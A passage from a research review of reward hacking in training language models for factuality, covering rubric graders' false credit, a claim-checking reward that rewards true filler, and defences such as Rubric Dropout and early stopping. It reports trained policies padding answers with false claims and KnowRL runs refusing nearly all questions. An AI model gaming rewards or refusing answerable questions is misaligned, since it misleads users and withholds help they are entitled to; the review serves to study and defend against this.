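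Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why each of 53,447 credits was wrong, and sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to say that Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 at St Mary's Hospital:

- **Partly met (36.0%).** The grader gives credit for the hospital although the year is missing.
- **Not stated (34.6%).** The grader infers a required point that the answer never makes.
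- **Too loosely matched (29.4%).** The grader gives credit because the answer discusses when and where the discovery happened, without checking the details.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger grader evidently makes fewer of these mistakes, but still makes the same kinds.

Even the policies trained with the strong grader got worse overall. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points more complete on the seven-point scale, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise.

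The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and only 8.6% went to criteria that require the grader to check whether something is true or absent. Suppose a penicillin rubric gives nine points for nine details and one point for making no false claims. An accurate answer with three of the details scores 4 out of 10, while a longer answer with seven of them and an invented story about Fleming's Nobel Prize scores 7.

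During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the medical policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other kind that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They ran each set-up only once and did not test whether giving more weight to accuracy would fix the problem.

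### Rewarding supported claims

Another option is a reward that checks facts directly. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues reproduced five training methods designed to make models more factual. They first rebuilt each method in its original setting, then applied all five to the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA and precision on biographies. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that web search results supported. Most methods start with a supervised stage, in which the model imitates example answers, so the table also shows TruthfulQA accuracy after that stage alone.

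| Method | TruthfulQA, supervised stage only | TruthfulQA, full training | Biography precision, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | 41.6% | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 43.1% | 42.4% | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | no separate stage | 43.5% | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 40.1% | 40.3% | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 23.6% | 23.1% | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 16.5% | 17.0% | 37.4% |

None of the methods made the model clearly more factual. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 18 points, but nearly all of that drop came before the reward had any effect. Training on the reward changed 38 answers from wrong to right and 42 from right to wrong. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that the answers a model imitates can matter more than the preferences it learns afterwards.

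FactGRPO's reward still has a serious flaw. It relies on claim checking, in this case against search results. If the answer makes T claims and the search results support S of them, the main part of the reward is

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

The 1 prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims, but it also makes the reward depend on the number of claims. Here are some answers to the penicillin question, including versions of answer B with true statements that don't help to answer it:

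| Answer | Supported claims, S | All claims, T | S/(1 + T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| B: one wrong date | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| D: true, but off the point | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B with 5 true filler claims | 7 | 8 | 0.78 |
| B with 20 true filler claims | 22 | 23 | 0.92 |

Five true but irrelevant claims are enough to lift the answer with the wrong date above the correct one. In general, adding one supported claim raises the reward by

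$$\frac{S+1}{T+2} - \frac{S}{T+1} = \frac{1 + (T-S)}{(T+1)(T+2)}$$

This gain is always positive, and for answers of the same length it grows with the number of unsupported claims, T − S. Adding a filler claim gains answer A 0.05 and answer B 0.10, so padding helps the less accurate answer more.

The relevance term in the full reward adds at most 0.1, and only when a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer. Amatya and colleagues found that biographies with more filler claims received higher rewards on average. Answers that tell the user nothing can also get passing grades.

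However, their experiment does not show that the policy learned to exploit this. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the low end of the range for methods that write long answers, and the average number of claims fell from 27.6 to 25.4. The reward barely changed, from 0.704 early in training to 0.718 at the end. The run had only 400 steps, about 11% of the published training, and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so it can neither confirm nor refute the original paper's finding that biography precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%.

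The claim checker's main weakness was rejecting true claims. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims using the same kind of evidence. Where their labels agreed, they upheld 97% of the checker's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. A policy trained on this reward would therefore often lose reward for true claims, and would rarely gain any from false ones.

The reproduction of FLAME, in its original setting with a 70-billion-parameter model, shows how ordinary preference labels can affect factual accuracy. The model judged which of its own answers followed instructions better, then trained on those preferences with DPO. According to GPT-4 Turbo, the version before this training won only 26.1% of comparisons with the version after it. But factual scores fell on all three tests, from 53.9 to 51.6 on biographies, from 44.3 to 43.7 on general factual questions and from 54.7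 to 51.5 on a third set.

FLAME instead ranks answers to factual questions by their share of supported claims. With these labels, the biography score fell only from 54.6 to 54.2, but the score on the third set still dropped by more than three points. The resulting model won 37.7% of comparisons with the model trained on ordinary preferences. These are single runs with small differences, but ordinary preference training also lowered the biography score in the original FLAME paper, from 44.7 to 42.3.

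### Rewards based on known answers

Answer keys avoid much of the uncertainty about what is true, but the developer still has to decide how to reward an answer that is missing or incomplete. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for admitting ignorance. If the policy has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for attempting an answer is

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

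On hard questions, refusing earns 1 point, and answering earns more than that on average only if the answer has more than a two-thirds chance of being correct. A policy that maximises this part of the reward will therefore refuse to answer whenever it is less than two-thirds sure. If refusing earned 0 points, the threshold would be one third.

In four of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL runs, the policy refused 97% to 100% of questions by the end of training. Fixing an error in how the software checked facts did not prevent this. But a run that used the paper's own settings and followed a supervised stage kept refusals at 0.2%, so the reward doesn't always lead to near-total refusal.

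On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the reported accuracy of KnowRL's released model rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Reported accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, and its refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0% of all questions.

FAITH had the opposite problem. It never refused in most tests, but its biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to 3. The supervised stage caused this because its example answers were short entries from question-answering datasets, and training on the reward did not restore the length. FAITH's apparent lead in biography precision comes from answers that average 0.4 supported claims. Known answers are a good basis for rewards on the kind of question they came from, but a policy trained this way may carry its habits over to questions that need a full explanation.

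### Better graders, varied criteria and early stopping

Using a stronger grader is the defence with the clearest measured effect. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it cut the loss of overall quality by more than half for medicine and by about four fifths for science. Retraining a grader can also reduce false passes, as Sun and colleagues found on computer tasks. But they tested the retrained grader on existing recordings, and a policy trained against it would shift towards the failures that the grader still accepts.

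Another defence is to change the criteria during training so that the policy can't rely on the same few weaknesses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. In tests on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised scores from a stronger grader by up to 3% on HealthBench's hard questions and up to 7% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. However, removing criteria can't make up for a missing accuracy check.

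*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fill such gaps before training. It simulates how a policy might exploit a rubric, then repairs the rubric so the grader detects the resulting faults. Other methods update rubrics during training, but they can respond only to tricks the policy has already learned.

Developers can also stop before the policy gets worse, if they can tell when that is. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader. They show the policy both the question and the rubric, have it write ten answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric:

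$$\Delta = \text{average of}\left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\right]$$

The average is per token, the short unit of text that a language model processes. At first the policy writes quite different answers when it can see the rubric, so Δ is well below zero. As the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric, Δ rises towards zero. With the weak graders, Δ stopped rising partway through training, while the training reward kept going up.

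In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward was highest. The peak in Δ is therefore a useful but imprecise guide to when to stop training, since an error of 100 steps is large for a run like that of the medical policy with the weak grader, which reached its best HealthBench score after 200 steps. Stopping at that point would have preserved the quarter of its gain that it later lost.

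The signal can't detect a fault in the rubric, because it measures only how closely the policy's usual answers resemble those it writes when shown the rubric. With the strong graders, Δ was still improving at the end of training, even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the starting model.
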